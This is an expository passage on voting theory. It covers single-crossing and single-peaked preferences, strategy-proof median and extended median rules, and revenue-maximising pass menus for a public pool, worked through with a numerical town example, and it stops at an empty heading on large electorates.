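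Single crossing and single-peakedness overlap more than the examples suggest. Suppose x, y and z are in increasing order and y is the favourite of some voter j. If voter i preferred z to y, every higher type would too, so j would have to be a lower type than i. If i also preferred x to y, every lower type would too, so j would have to be a higher type than i. Since j can't be both, nobody ranks y below both x and z. So if every option is somebody's favourite, single-crossing preferences are also single-peaked. They can fail to be single-peaked only when some option is nobody's favourite, such as B after the cost overrun.

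### How the earlier conditions are related

Economists proved versions of the theorem from assumptions that look quite different. Roberts studied voting on an income tax with a constant rate. He assumed hierarchical adherence, which means that the order of people from poorest to richest by income is the same whichever tax is in force. This gives their preferences over the taxes a single order too.

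Grandmont's condition, intermediate preferences, allows people to differ in several traits, such as income and age, with each person represented as a point in space. Demange explains that Grandmont showed the majority agrees with a person at a total median, a point where every dividing plane through it leaves half the population on each side. With one trait, each dividing plane is a single point and the ordinary median qualifies. With more traits, there is usually no such point. For example, if three people's traits form the corners of a triangle, every point has a line through it that puts two of them on one side.

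Demange replaces the line of traits with a network. Her theorem covers a branching tree, such as a road network on which people differ by where they live. For an odd number of voters with intermediate and strict preferences, the majority again agrees with the preferences at one point on the tree. *Majority voting and the single-crossing property when voters belong to separate groups* (2013) instead relaxes the single order by requiring an order only within each group.

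Rothstein's order restriction orders only the voters, whereas single crossing also requires higher types to favour options further along some order. When preferences are strict, the leftmost voter's ranking of the options, from best to worst, can serve as that order. Any voter who prefers a later option to an earlier one disagrees with the leftmost voter, so by Rothstein's condition everyone further right also prefers the later option, as single crossing requires. Saporiti and Tohmé prove a similar equivalence by renumbering the types.

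Gans and Smart could therefore treat the earlier order restrictions as cases of one condition. When people differ along one dimension, which restriction to use is mostly a matter of convenience. A model with a measurable trait can use slopes or increasing differences, while a researcher with recorded rankings can check them directly for Rothstein's order. Grandmont's framework allows for more than one trait, but its majority result then needs a further, demanding assumption about how those traits are distributed.

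### A weaker condition that protects only the winner

Black's argument requires a weaker condition than single-peakedness. If m is the median favourite and z lies to its left, the argument requires only that every voter whose favourite is at m or further right prefers m to z. It doesn't matter how these voters rank other options that are nobody's favourite.

Barberà and Moreno (2008), in *Top Monotonicity*, build a condition on this observation. When the options lie on a line and each voter has one favourite, the condition requires each voter to prefer any other voter's favourite to every option that lies beyond it, moving away from their own favourite. This guarantees that the median favourite is a Condorcet winner. The full definition also allows ties and weakens the requirement for some comparisons that involve tied favourites. It must hold separately for any three options that are each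 some voter's favourite.

Single-peaked preferences satisfy top monotonicity directly. Single-crossing preferences satisfy it because, as shown above, nobody ranks a voter's favourite below options on both sides of it. Other preferences can satisfy it too, as in one of Barberà and Moreno's examples, where three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as xyzw, zwyx and wzxy. The preferences are not single-peaked, because three different options come last. They are not single-crossing either, because each voter ranks some pair of options the opposite way from both of the others, so no voter can be in the middle of a single-crossing order. But the preferences are top monotonic along the line x, y, z, w, and the median favourite, z, beats each other option by two votes to one.

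Top monotonicity, unlike single crossing, allows majority cycles among the options below the winner. In another of their examples, three voters have the rankings x, y, w, z; w, z, x, y; and w, y, z, x. Two of them put w first, so it wins, but x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If a court blocked w, the town would have no Condorcet winner. Under single crossing, it could move to the median type's next choice.

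Top monotonicity is therefore useful for predicting the result on a fixed agenda, but less useful for studying how the result changes when options are removed. Barberà and Moreno suggest applying it where households can buy a private alternative, such as schooling, and so may have one good option at a zero tax and another at a substantial tax. If every option is somebody's favourite, top monotonicity reduces to single-peakedness.

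### When the voters or the options change

Best choices never fall as type rises, so a rise in the median type cannot lower the tax or the level of the public good the town chooses. If the type 1 household sells its home to a household of type 5, the median rises from 2.6 to 3.5, and the town moves from B to C, which now wins three votes to two. The tax rises from 3 to 6 and the public good from 4 to 9.

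Changes in household types that leave the median type the same do not affect the town's choice. If the type 4 household became type 40, the average type would rise from 2.52 to 9.72, but the town would still choose B. With only a few packages, a small rise in the median type may also have no effect, since every type between 2 and 3 chooses B. If the town could instead buy any amount of the public good at a tax of 1 per unit, type θ would choose g = θ²/4. A rise in the median from 2.6 to 3.5 would then raise both the tax and the public good from 1.69 to about 3.06.

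When the feasible set shrinks, the result stays the same as long as the median type's best pair remains feasible. A tax limit of 5 excludes C and leaves the choice at B. A limit of 2 leaves only A. If a tax limit excludes the current choice, the new choice must have a lower tax. It must also have less of the public good, because otherwise it would have dominated the old choice. A minimum level of the public good that excludes the current choice raises both the tax and the amount of the public good.

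Removing a middle option can move the result in either direction. If B is withdrawn, the median type, 2.6, prefers C to A, so the tax doubles. If the median type were 2.4, the town would move down to A instead. Package D is no longer dominated without B, but it loses to both A and C with either median. An official who cannot change the result by reordering the votes may therefore still change it by keeping a package off the ballot.

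A fall in the cost of the public good expands the feasible set, but single crossing alone does not determine whether the tax rises or falls. Suppose each unit of the good costs each household c, and a household of type θ has utility θ√g − t, where g is the quantity of the good and t is the tax. The median type chooses g = θ²/(4c²) and pays θ²/(4c), so halving the cost doubles the tax. If households instead suffer a loss of θ/g from crime, their utility is −θ/g − t. The median type then chooses g = √(θ/c) and pays √(θc), so halving the cost cuts the tax by about 29%. Both sets of preferences satisfy the condition, and the town buys more of the good in both cases. Whether the tax rises depends on how quickly the median household's benefit from extra units declines.

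### Stability without efficiency

The theorem guarantees that the result is stable but not that it is efficient, because a vote records only which of two pairs each household prefers, without measuring how much the household would gain or lose.

Suppose the highest household in the original town has type 8 instead of type 4. The median is still 2.6, and B still beats C by three votes to two. Measured in units of tax, moving from B to C would gain type 8 a benefit of 5 and type 3.5 a benefit of 0.5, while the other three households would lose 2, 1.5 and 0.4. Total net benefit would rise from 18.2 to 19.8, so type 8 could compensate all the losers and still be better off. But it can't do this when everyone must pay the same tax, so the majority keeps B.

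For these preferences, the package with the highest total benefit is the one the average type prefers, but majority voting selects the one the median type prefers. Both can be the same package, as in the original town, where the average type of 2.52 also prefers B. Majority voting may provide too little of the public good when a few households value it much more than the rest, because the average then exceeds the median, and too much when a few value it much less.

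The vote does satisfy a weaker standard. If the median type has a single best pair, switching to any other feasible pair would hurt the median household, so no switch can help some people without hurting others. This holds only for the pairs on the agenda. Berliant and Boyer point out that, for an income tax with a constant rate, there is generally some tax with varying rates that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. A constant-rate tax can therefore win every vote against other constant rates and still be wasteful.

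Changing the voting rule can also raise expected total benefit. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016) study voters with private information whose preferences are both single-crossing and single-peaked. Under the rule they derive, people vote on the options in sequence, and the required majority can differ from one option to the next instead of being fixed at half.

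## Voting rules that reward honest reports

The representative voter theorem identifies the policy pair that a majority would choose if every household voted honestly. But a town cannot observe how much a household values policing, so it has to ask, and a household may lie if that gets it a better result. Suppose that everyone must get the same policy pair, so the town cannot charge households different amounts depending on their answers. Under the simplest rule, the town asks each household for its best pair and chooses the median. The median is well defined because the undominated pairs form a chain, so the town can order the reports from smallest to largest.

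### Why nobody gains by misreporting to the median rule

In the town with packages A = (1, 1), B = (3, 4) and C = (6, 9), types 1 and 1.5 report A, type 2.6 reports B, and types 3.5 and 4 report C. The median report is B. The table shows what each household could get by reporting a different package.

| Household | Honest report | Utility from B | Other results it could bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
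| Type 1 | A | −1 | C, worth −3 |
| Type 1.5 | A | 0 | C, worth −1.5 |
| Type 2.6 | B | 2.2 | A, worth 1.6, or C, worth 1.8 |
| Type 3.5 | C | 4 | A, worth 2.5 |
| Type 4 | C | 5 | A, worth 3 |

The households that want less than B can only push the result up, and those that want more can only push it down.

The general proof has the same form. Let x be the result when a household reports honestly, and suppose the household's best pair is smaller than x. Its ballot is already below the median, so moving it to any other pair up to x doesn't change the result. Moving it above x either leaves the result at x or raises it to some larger pair y. Since x is on somebody's ballot, it is the best pair of some type, and that type is higher than the household's own because best pairs never fall as type rises. The higher type likes x at least as much as y, so by the single-crossing condition the household,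 being a lower type, strictly prefers x to y and would lose by raising the result. The same argument in reverse covers households whose best pair is larger than x.

With single-peaked preferences, a household rejects the move from x to y because y is further from its peak. Under single-crossing, the household's ranking could have any number of peaks, so the argument relies instead on another type, whose best pair is x, and on how the two types are ordered.

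### Groups of households

By the same reasoning, Saporiti and Tohmé prove that no group can misreport so that all its members gain, whichever options are on the agenda. Suppose several households coordinate their reports to raise the result from x to y, and all of them prefer y. No household whose best pair is x or smaller would join, for the reason given above. Every member's best pair is therefore above x, so their honest ballots are already above the median, and changing them cannot raise the median.

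This result does not cover bribes. Moving from B to C would benefit type 3.5 by 0.5 and type 4 by 1, and harm type 2.6 by only 0.4. If the two higher types secretly paid type 2.6 a total of 0.5 to report C, all three would be better off.

### Which reports are possible

Under a strategy-proof rule, no voter can gain from any possible misreport, so the rule's designer must first specify which reports are possible. With single-peaked preferences on a known line, a voter may report any ranking that is single-peaked on that line, whatever the others report. Single crossing is a property of the whole electorate, so whether one ranking is acceptable depends on the other voters' rankings. For example, the ranking B, A, C satisfies single crossing alongside A, B, C and C, B, A, but not alongside A, C, B and C, B, A.

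Elkind and colleagues describe several ways to encourage honest reports. If an observable trait such as age fixes the order of the voters, and each voter must submit a ranking that fits their place in it, the median voter is always the same person and nobody else can affect the result. A more permissive rule accepts any report that leaves the whole set of rankings single-crossing. A voter can then change who the median is, but cannot gain by doing so.

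Saporiti and Tohmé require only that the voters' true rankings be single-crossing together, and they let a voter who misreports submit any ranking. They also propose a procedure in which voters, instead of reporting rankings, elect one of themselves as a representative, who then chooses the policy. In the town, electing a household means choosing the package it likes best, so type 2.6 would win and choose B.

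### Fixed ballots

The median is one member of a larger family. In 1980 Hervé Moulin studied rules that add ballots of their own to those of the voters. With n voters, the rule sets n − 1 fixed ballots in advance and chooses

median(b₁, …, bₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where each b is a voter's reported best option and each α is a fixed ballot. This is an extended median rule. Moulin proved that, when voters may have any single-peaked preferences on a given line, these are the only rules that are strategy-proof, treat all voters alike and never choose an option that everyone ranks below another.

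Like a majority requirement, the fixed ballots set how many voters are needed to move the result above a given option. There are 2n − 1 ballots in total, so the result is above the option only if at least n ballots are. If k of the fixed ballots are above it, at least n − k voters must also vote above it. The table applies four sets of fixed ballots to the five households.

| Fixed ballots | Votes needed to go above A | Votes needed to go above B | Result |
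|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C, C | 3 | 3 | B |
| A, A, A, C | 4 | 4 | A |
| A, B, C, C | 2 | 3 | B |
| B, B, B, B | 1 | 5 | B |

The first row is the ordinary median. The second requires four of the five households to agree before the town spends more than the minimum. The last makes B the default, and the town leaves it only if all five households want to move in the same direction. In every such rule, the number of votes needed stays the same or rises along the chain, because fewer fixed ballots lie above a larger option. With an even number of voters, an odd number of fixed ballots also determines which of the two middle reports wins.

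### Saporiti's theorem

Saporiti asked which of these rules remain strategy-proof under single crossing, and whether there are any others. His model has a finite list of options in a fixed order, and no voter is indifferent between any two of them. Every voter's ranking comes from a set that satisfies the single-crossing condition and is maximal, meaning that adding any other ranking would violate the condition. The set is common knowledge, but each voter's ranking is private.

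Saporiti considers rules that are anonymous, so that swapping two voters' reports makes no difference, and unanimous, so that an option wins if it is everyone's favourite. He proves that such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is an extended median rule whose n − 1 fixed ballots all lie on options that are best in some ranking in the set. In a 2008 draft, he allowed fixed ballots only at the two ends of the order. The published version allows many more rules, including those with a default in the middle.

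One half of the theorem follows from the proof for the median, which requires the result x to be some type's best option. If every fixed ballot is also some type's best option, this holds whichever ballot is the median, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The argument also extends to groups.

Other rules qualify if any of the three requirements is dropped. A rule that always chooses B is anonymous and strategy-proof but not unanimous. A rule that always chooses the first household's favourite is unanimous and strategy-proof but not anonymous.

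### A fixed ballot on an option that is nobody's best

Suppose again that a cost overrun raises the tax for B from 3 to 4, so B is no longer anyone's best package. Types between 2 and 2.5 now rank the packages A, C, B, and types between 2.5 and 3 rank them C, A, B. The town's four possible rankings then match those in Saporiti's example of what goes wrong.

For example, three households have types 1, 2.2 and 4, and there are two fixed ballots, one for B and one for C. The households' honest reports are A, A and C, so the five ballots are A, A, B, C and C, and the median, B, wins. The type 2.2 household gets 1.2 from A, 0.6 from C and 0.4 from B. If it reports C instead of A, the median becomes C and it gains 0.2.

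The proof fails here because, after the overrun, no type has B as its best option. Normally, a household that pushes the result up from B loses, because the type that likes B best prefers it to any higher option, and every lower type must then do so too. Without such a type, type 2.2 can prefer C to B. A town that wrote a default of B into its rule when B cost 3 would therefore have to change the rule after the overrun. The ordinary median avoids this problem because its fixed ballots are at the two ends of the list, and each end is some type's best option in every maximal set.

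Saporiti also concludes from the theorem that preferences must be single-peaked over the options the rule can choose, since each of those options is somebody's best. Preferences may not be single-peaked over the full list, because single crossing allows rankings that dip in the middle, but a strategy-proof rule of this kind never chooses the options that cause the dip. After the overrun, for instance, the rule can only choose A or C.

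The theorem holds only if the set of rankings is maximal. Suppose there are two households, and each can only be of type 1 or type 4. A rule that chooses their favourite package if they agree, and B if they disagree, is strategy-proof, even though B is neither type's favourite. When they disagree, type 1 could only change B to C by misreporting, which it likes less, and type 4 could only change B to A, which it likes less. After the overrun, the rule is no longer strategy-proof if type 2.2 is also allowed, because that type prefers C to B.

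### Why the rules use only best options

Voters in Saporiti's model report whole rankings, but the theorem implies that the rule uses only the top choice in each. He first proves that this follows from the rule rewarding honest reports. The case of two households shows the main idea. Suppose the rule chooses x when the first household submits one ranking and y when it submits another, although p is the best option in both. The second household must prefer both x and y to p. Otherwise it could copy the first household's report, and p would win unanimously.

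Under single crossing, however, if an option is somebody's favorite, nobody ranks it below options on both sides of it. So x and y must be on the same side of p. Saporiti excludes this case by using maximality to find further rankings that must belong to the set, until he reaches one at which a household could gain by lying. He extends the result to larger groups by holding the other voters' reports fixed.

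With the other reports fixed, each household faces an interval of results, from what it gets by reporting the lowest possible type to what it gets by reporting the highest. If its best option lies within the interval, it gets that option. Otherwise it gets the nearer end. In the original town, type 1 faces the interval from B to C and gets B, while type 2.6 faces A to C and can choose freely.

The fixed ballots are the outcomes the town sets for electorates in which some households are of the highest type and the rest are of the lowest. With five households, there are four fixed ballots, because one, two, three or four households can be of the highest type. These four ballots determine the result for every other set of reports. For example, the ballots A, B, C, C mean that the town chooses A when one household is of the highest type, B when two are, and C when three or four are.

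The rule uses only each household's best option, so it cannot respond to how strongly people feel. If the type 4 household in the original town became type 8, the package with the highest total benefit would change from B to C. But the household would report C in both cases, so every rule in Saporiti's family would produce the same result. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi choose the majority requirements that work best on average. Payments that differ between households can elicit more information.

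### From ordered options to policy pairs

Saporiti's theorem concerns options ordered in a list, whereas pairs of a tax and a public good lie in a plane. The theorem still applies to the undominated pairs, although Saporiti does not make this application. These pairs form a chain, and along it the condition for contested pairs is the same condition that Saporiti assumes. Each household reports one pair, and the median report sets both the tax and the public good.

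Taking the median tax and the median level of the public good separately would give the same result, because the tax and the level rise together along the chain. This would not work if households could report pairs off the chain. For example, the reports (1, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 4) have a median tax of 3 and a median level of 3, but (3, 3) is not one of the four packages.

The application requires a finite number of undominated pairs and no household indifferent between two of them. The possible rankings must also form a maximal set. Packages A, B and C meet this requirement because each of the three comparisons has its own cut-off, which gives four rankings, the most that single crossing allows. If the dominated package D = (4, 3) stayed on the list, the set would no longer be maximal, because one could add the ranking C, D, B, A above all the others without breaking the order, even though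 no household that wants lower taxes and more of the public good would rank D above B.

If the town can choose any tax on a continuous scale, the median of the reported best pairs is still strategy-proof, because the proof does not depend on the number of options. The claim that no other kind of rule works is harder to extend to a continuous scale, because Saporiti's proof relies on finite lists to ensure that its search for new rankings ends.

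### How restrictive the assumption is

Once there are more than a few options, single crossing allows far fewer rankings than single-peakedness on a fixed line.

| Options | Single-crossing, at most | Single-peaked | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | 46 | 512 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 191 | 524,288 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

When every option is somebody's first choice, Saporiti's strategy-proof rules are exactly Moulin's. The single-crossing rankings are then also single-peaked, so with ten options, going from 512 single-peaked rankings to 46 single-crossing ones adds no new anonymous and unanimous strategy-proof rule, even though it leaves fewer possible misreports.

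A more serious problem is that a town may not know whether its households' preferences belong to such a set. In the running example, every household values the public good at θ√g. Suppose some households instead value it at θg, perhaps because extra patrols do not lose value as quickly for them. With B at its original tax of 3, these households' cut-offs in θ are 0.6 between B and C, 0.625 between A and C, and about 0.67 between A and B. Those with θ between 0.6 and 0.625 rank the packages A, C, B, and those with θ between 0.625 and about 0.67 rank them C, A, B.

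Each group satisfies the single-crossing condition by itself. Together, their members can have any of the six rankings of the three packages, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategy-proof rule that can choose each package is a dictatorship. The median rule, for example, can reward a false report. Suppose a household with utility 0.61g − t votes with households of types 2.6 and 4 from the original group. Their honest reports are A, B and C, so B wins. But the first household gets −0.56 from B and −0.51 from C, so it does better by reporting C, which makes C the median.

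Saporiti acknowledges that a planner needs some information about preferences to describe the permitted set, though not about any particular person's. He replies, following Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly, that single-peakedness has a similar drawback, because people must know the line before they can tell whether their own ranking is allowed. For political candidates, that line may not be obvious. The reply is fair, but single crossing is still the more demanding assumption. A town that knows only that its households' preferences over ten packages are single-peaked has to allow for 512 rankings. To rely on single crossing, it also has to believe that at most 46 of those rankings can occur, and that they follow one order.

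### Reports outside the permitted set

Even if the true preferences are single-crossing, someone may submit a ranking that does not fit. Saporiti thinks forbidding this is neither realistic nor democratic, so he considers rules that accept every possible ranking. He shows that his rules still give nobody a reason to lie, as long as all the true preferences belong to the permitted set. The proof for the median still works because it uses the fact that the honest result is some type's best option and assumes nothing about the false report.

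This guarantee covers one voter's misreport while the others' reports stay within the set. If someone else's report falls outside the set, honesty may no longer be best. Suppose that, after the overrun, type 2.2 votes with two households, one that reports B by mistake and one that reports C. An honest report of A makes B the median, but a report of C makes C the median, which type 2.2 prefers to B. The town could prevent this by leaving B off the ballot, but only if it knew that B was nobody's best package.

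A weaker standard requires only that no lie be obviously profitable. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) examines which median rules meet this standard when voters can have any preferences. A lie is obviously profitable if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of honesty, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst possible result of honesty. The ordinary median with five voters allows no such lies. If four voters report the same option, that option wins whatever the fifth reports. Any option can therefore win under any report, so every report has the same best and worst possible results. A voter may still gain by lying, but needs to know something about the other ballots.

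### When all increasing, concave preferences are possible

Economists often assume only that people want more of every good and have concave utility functions, so that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse one. *A Gibbad-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies* (Moreno and Moscoso, 2001) shows that these assumptions are generally too weak for honest voting without a dictator. In the paper, a group chooses one bundle of public goods for everyone, using a rule that must allow for every continuous, increasing and concave utility function. If the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences, and its undominated outcomes satisfy a condition on their positions, then it is dictatorial whenever everyone strictly prefers more of each good.

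The condition is that for any two of the results there is a third such that none of the three is at least as good, in every dimension, as a mixture of the other two. People could then rank the three in any order. Applying this to the town means replacing the tax with how far it falls below 6, the highest tax on offer. Everyone faces the same tax, so this amount is a second good that all households share and want more of. Packages A, B and C become (5, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 9). A mixture of three parts A and two parts C is (3, 4.2), which is better than B.

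The three packages therefore satisfy the condition, and by the theorem every strategy-proof rule that can choose all of them is a dictatorship. Yet the median is strategy-proof for the same three packages if every household has utility θ√g − t. Those utility functions are also continuous, increasing and concave, but Moreno and Moscoso let each household have any such function regardless of what the others have, which removes the single order of types. Their theorem allows, for example, the households with utility θg − t, which single crossing excludes.

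The costs of the packages also matter. If C cost 7 instead of 6, a mixture of two parts A and one part C would have a tax of 3 and a public-good level of about 3.7, which is worse than B. No household with concave utility could rank B last, so all such households would have single-peaked preferences over A, B and C, and the median would be strategy-proof without requiring an order of types. Moreno and Moscoso give a similar example, where two public goods can be provided in any combination inside a quarter circle. Along the curved edge, everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and choosing the median of their best points is strategy-proof and not dictatorial.

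That escape requires concavity, because without it some household could rank B last whatever C costs. Moreno's *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic* allows all continuous and increasing utility functions, concave or not. When everyone strictly wants more of each good, any strategy-proof rule with three or more undominated outcomes is then dictatorial.

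These theorems assume that everyone gets the same bundle. Moreno and Moscoso (2011), in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods*, extend them to cases where people also consume private goods and so can pay different amounts. When preferences are convex, their dictatorship result needs at least two public goods, so it does not cover a town with one public good and one private good, such as money. Non-dictatorial strategy-proof rules exist there. For such economies, they cite a 1999 result by Serizawa that any strategy-proof rule that balances the budget and treats people symmetrically must divide the cost of the public good equally. A uniform tax therefore follows from these requirements and does not have to be assumed.

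## Personal taxes, fees and the best rule under private information

A uniform tax suits police patrols, which protect every household whether or not it pays. A town can, however, turn people away from a swimming pool. If the pool also has room for everyone, so that one household's visit doesn't interfere with another's, economists call it an excludable public good. The town can charge households different amounts for different levels of access, but it doesn't know how much each household values the pool.

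### A menu of passes

Suppose the town sells yearly passes. A pass has a fee t, in hundreds of dollars, and gives access q, the share of opening days it covers. The bundle (t, q) can differ between households. A household of type θ gets utility θq − t², so each extra dollar of the fee lowers utility by more than the one before. Types are spread evenly between 1 and 2.

Goswami uses this utility function with q as a buyer's chance of winning an object. He also lets q stand for a share of a good, such as the right to sell some of a firm's brands. Reading q as access to a pool is an illustration, not his application.

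A household is indifferent between a bundle (t, q) and a larger one (t′, q′) if its type is

θ = (t′² − t²)/(q′ − q).

The town offers a partial pass, (1, 0.8), and a full pass, (1.149, 1). Households can also buy nothing, (0, 0). The cut-off between no pass and the partial pass is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the cut-off between the two passes is 0.32/0.2 = 1.6.

| Bundle | Types that choose it | Share of households | Revenue per household in town |
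|---|---|---|---|
| No pass (0, 0) | 1 to 1.25 | 25% | 0 |
| Partial pass (1, 0.8) | 1.25 to 1.6 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Full pass (1.149, 1) | 1.6 to 2 | 40% | 0.46 |

Expected revenue is therefore about 0.81, or $81 per household. The town could get the same result by asking households for their types and assigning the bundles itself. Nobody would have a reason to lie, because each type would get its favourite bundle on the menu.

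### Why only neighbouring types matter

A rule that assigns bundles to types must satisfy incentive constraints, each requiring that one type not prefer the bundle meant for another. With ten types there are 90 constraints, which single crossing reduces to the 18 local constraints between adjacent types.

The local constraints alone force bundles to rise with type. Suppose two adjacent types get different bundles. Neither wants to lie, so each type's bundle is its best choice from the two. Since best choices never fall as type rises, the higher type gets the larger bundle.

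The remaining constraints follow from the local ones. Take types 1.1, 1.5 and 1.8, which get no pass, the partial pass and the full pass. To check that type 1.1 does not want the full pass:

1. Type 1.5 weakly prefers the partial pass to the full pass, by its own local constraint.
2. Type 1.1 is lower, so it strictly prefers the partial pass to the full pass.
3. Type 1.1 weakly prefers no pass to the partial pass, by its local constraint.
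4. Type 1.1 therefore prefers no pass to the full pass.

The same steps in reverse show that a person of type 1.8 does not want to go without a pass. On a longer menu, we apply the argument to one bundle at a time, in order.

Without single crossing, checking only the constraints between neighbouring types is not enough. Suppose a household would get a benefit of 0.9 from the partial pass and 1.5 from the full pass, perhaps because the partial pass excludes the days it most wants to swim. The fees lower its utility by 1 for the partial pass and 1.32 for the full pass, so it prefers no pass to the partial pass but prefers the full pass to no pass. If the town assigned it no pass, the local constraint would hold, but the household would still misreport its type to get the full pass. When people differ in several traits, there may be no way to order their types, and then we can't identify which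 constraints are local.

### Goswami's two conditions

The usual way to design a menu is to decide how much access each type should get and then find fees that make people willing to report their type truthfully. Roger Myerson's 1981 analysis of auctions does this with a formula that assumes utility is linear in the payment. Goswami treats payment and access as one bundle and uses only people's rankings of these bundles. He studies rich single-crossing sets of preferences, and his results also hold for closed intervals of types such as [1, 2].

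He proves that a rule with finitely many bundles is strategy-proof if it is monotone and its indirect preference correspondence is continuous. Both properties are necessary even when there are infinitely many bundles.

A rule is monotone if a higher type never gets a smaller bundle. The indirect preference correspondence maps each type to its indifference curve through the bundle it receives. It is continuous if, as types approach any type θ from above or below, their bundles approach one that θ finds exactly as good as its own.

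With finitely many bundles, the assignment changes only in jumps, so continuity requires the type at each jump to be indifferent between the bundles on either side. In the pool example, type 1.25 must be indifferent between no pass and the partial pass, and type 1.6 between the partial and full passes. By the single-crossing condition, every type above 1.25 then strictly prefers the partial pass to no pass, and every type below 1.25 has the opposite preference. This establishes the local constraints, and the four steps above establish the remaining constraints.

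Goswami shows with examples that neither monotonicity nor continuity is enough alone. If the town gave the partial pass to types below 1.25 and no pass to types above, the type at 1.25 would still be indifferent, so continuity would hold, but every other household would get the bundle it liked less. If the town instead switched from no pass to the partial pass at type 1.4, the assignment would be monotone, but types between 1.25 and 1.4 would get no pass although they preferred the partial one, so they would claim to be higher types.

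The theorem can fail when a rule uses a continuum of bundles. In one of Goswami's examples, utility is θq − t, types again run from 1 to 2, and type θ pays (θ − 1)/3 for access of θ − 1. Bundles rise smoothly with type, so both conditions hold. But access costs only 1/3 per unit and is worth at least 1 per unit to everyone, so every household would claim to be type 2. When the bundles have no jumps, continuity does not restrict the price. Households report honestly only if each small increase in access costs exactly what it is worth to the type that receives it.

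### The menu that raises the most revenue

The theorem lets a designer who allows at most three bundles look for the best menu by searching over three bundles and two cut-offs, rather than over every possible assignment of bundles to preferences. Goswami proves that a revenue-maximising menu exists for any such limit on the number of bundles, provided the distribution of types has no gaps and no single type has positive probability.

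Myerson's method is less convenient here. With utility θq − t², his formula gives t² instead of t, so expected revenue is the integral of a square root that contains another integral.

The menu of two passes gives households no reason to misreport their type, but it does not maximise revenue. If the town sold only a full pass at a fee of 1, every household would buy it, though type 1 would be indifferent between buying and not buying. Revenue would be 1 instead of 0.81. Goswami uses constrained optimisation to show that selling only the full pass is the best menu, but there is a shorter argument.

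If a step up in access on a menu has cut-off θ, it raises t² by θ per unit of access, and a share 2 − θ of households take it. Each unit of access therefore adds θ(2 − θ), which is at most 1, to the average of t² over all households. A pass covers at most one unit, so the average of t² is at most 1. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average fee is also at most 1.

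The partial pass can still help a town that has set the full fee too high. With only the full pass at 1.149, the cut-off would be 1.32 and revenue would be about 0.78. Adding the partial pass brings in types between 1.25 and 1.32, but types between 1.32 and 1.6 switch to it from the full pass. The revenue gained from the first group is slightly larger than the revenue lost from the second, so the total rises to 0.81.

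The town can offer this menu to each household separately because the pool has room for everyone. A seller with one object cannot treat several buyers separately, because their chances of winning must not add up to more than one. Goswami handles this by letting a buyer win only if nobody else has a higher type.

### Choosing the best voting rule

If everyone pays the same tax for patrols, the town has no personal fees to adjust, but it can still choose the voting rule that selects its one package. By Saporiti's theorem, every anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rule is an extended median rule, so the best one depends on where the town places its fixed ballots. With five households and three packages, there are 15 possible rules. Gershkov and colleagues calculate that there were 47,698,420 such rules for the 1991 vote on Germany's capital, in which 658 members of parliament chose among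 four options.

They show that each of these rules is equivalent to a sequence of votes. The town considers its packages from smallest to largest, and at each one people vote yes to adopt it and stop, or no to continue. With n voters, the number of yes votes a package needs is n minus the number of fixed ballots on that package or smaller ones. For example, with five voters and the fixed ballots A, B, C and C, package A needs four yes votes, B needs three and C needs one.

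Because this threshold never rises, households can vote honestly, saying no until their favourite comes up and yes from then on. Voting yes too early changes the outcome only if that vote completes the required majority. In that case the others who voted yes would keep doing so, so the household could have voted no and still stopped the process at its favourite or sooner. Voting no to its favourite, or to anything after it, could lead only to packages that it likes less. This reasoning assumes that every package is somebody's favourite and that the other voters switch from no to yes at most once.

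Some American tax laws use similar rules. In Nebraska, according to Gershkov and colleagues, the legislature needs a simple majority for property-tax increases in line with consumer prices, and a three-quarters majority for larger increases of up to 5%. Increases above 5% require a referendum.

### How to set the thresholds

Gershkov and colleagues look for the rule with the highest expected total benefit. They assume that the designer knows how types are distributed but not any household's type, and that households' types are independent.

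Suppose the types of the five households are spread evenly between 1 and 5, and each has utility θ√g − t. The packages are again A = (1, 1), B = (3, 4) and C = (6, 9). Households below type 2 prefer A to B. Their average type is 1.5, so moving from A to B lowers their utility by 0.5 on average. Households above type 2 have an average type of 3.5 and gain 1.5 on average. The table shows the expected change in total benefit from choosing the larger package.

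| Households that prefer the smaller package | B instead of A | C instead of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −3 |

The town should therefore stop at A only if at least four households prefer it to B, and stop at B if at least three prefer it to C. The fixed ballots A, B, C, C produce these thresholds.

In general, let G be the average gain from the smaller package among households that prefer it, and L the average loss from it among those that prefer the larger one. The smaller package should win if its supporters make up at least a share

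β = L/(G + L)

of the voters. For A against B, β is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 5 rounds up to four. For B against C, β is 0.5, which gives a threshold of three. The formula gives the best rule if β falls from each comparison to the next, as it does here. When utility is linear in the type, this holds for many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential.

The ordinary median rule has a threshold of three for both A and B. It differs from the best rule only when exactly three households prefer A to B, which happens about 9% of the time. The median rule then chooses A, although B's expected total benefit is 1.5 higher. The rules differ because the median rule gives every household one vote, even though a household that prefers B can be up to 3 above the cut-off and one that prefers A can be at most 1 below it. Skewness does not explain the difference, since the distribution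 is symmetric.

If the town asks households for their types and chooses the best package for the average, a household may gain by lying. Suppose two households have types 2.6 and 3.2. Their average is 2.9, so the town would choose B. But type 3.2 prefers C and can get it by claiming to be type 5. Francis Galton made a similar objection in a 1907 letter to *Nature*, which Gershkov and colleagues quote. He wrote that averaging gives cranks influence in proportion to their crankiness, and he recommended the median instead.

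A compromise can also need more protection than any fixed majority rule provides. In another of their examples, voters gain a little from their favourite of three options, nothing from their second choice, and lose heavily from their last. Nobody ranks the middle option last, but under any fixed majority rule an extreme that some voters rank last can win. The town can avoid this by voting first on the lowest option, which needs unanimity, and then on the middle one, which needs only one yes vote.

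### Large electorates and unequal incomes

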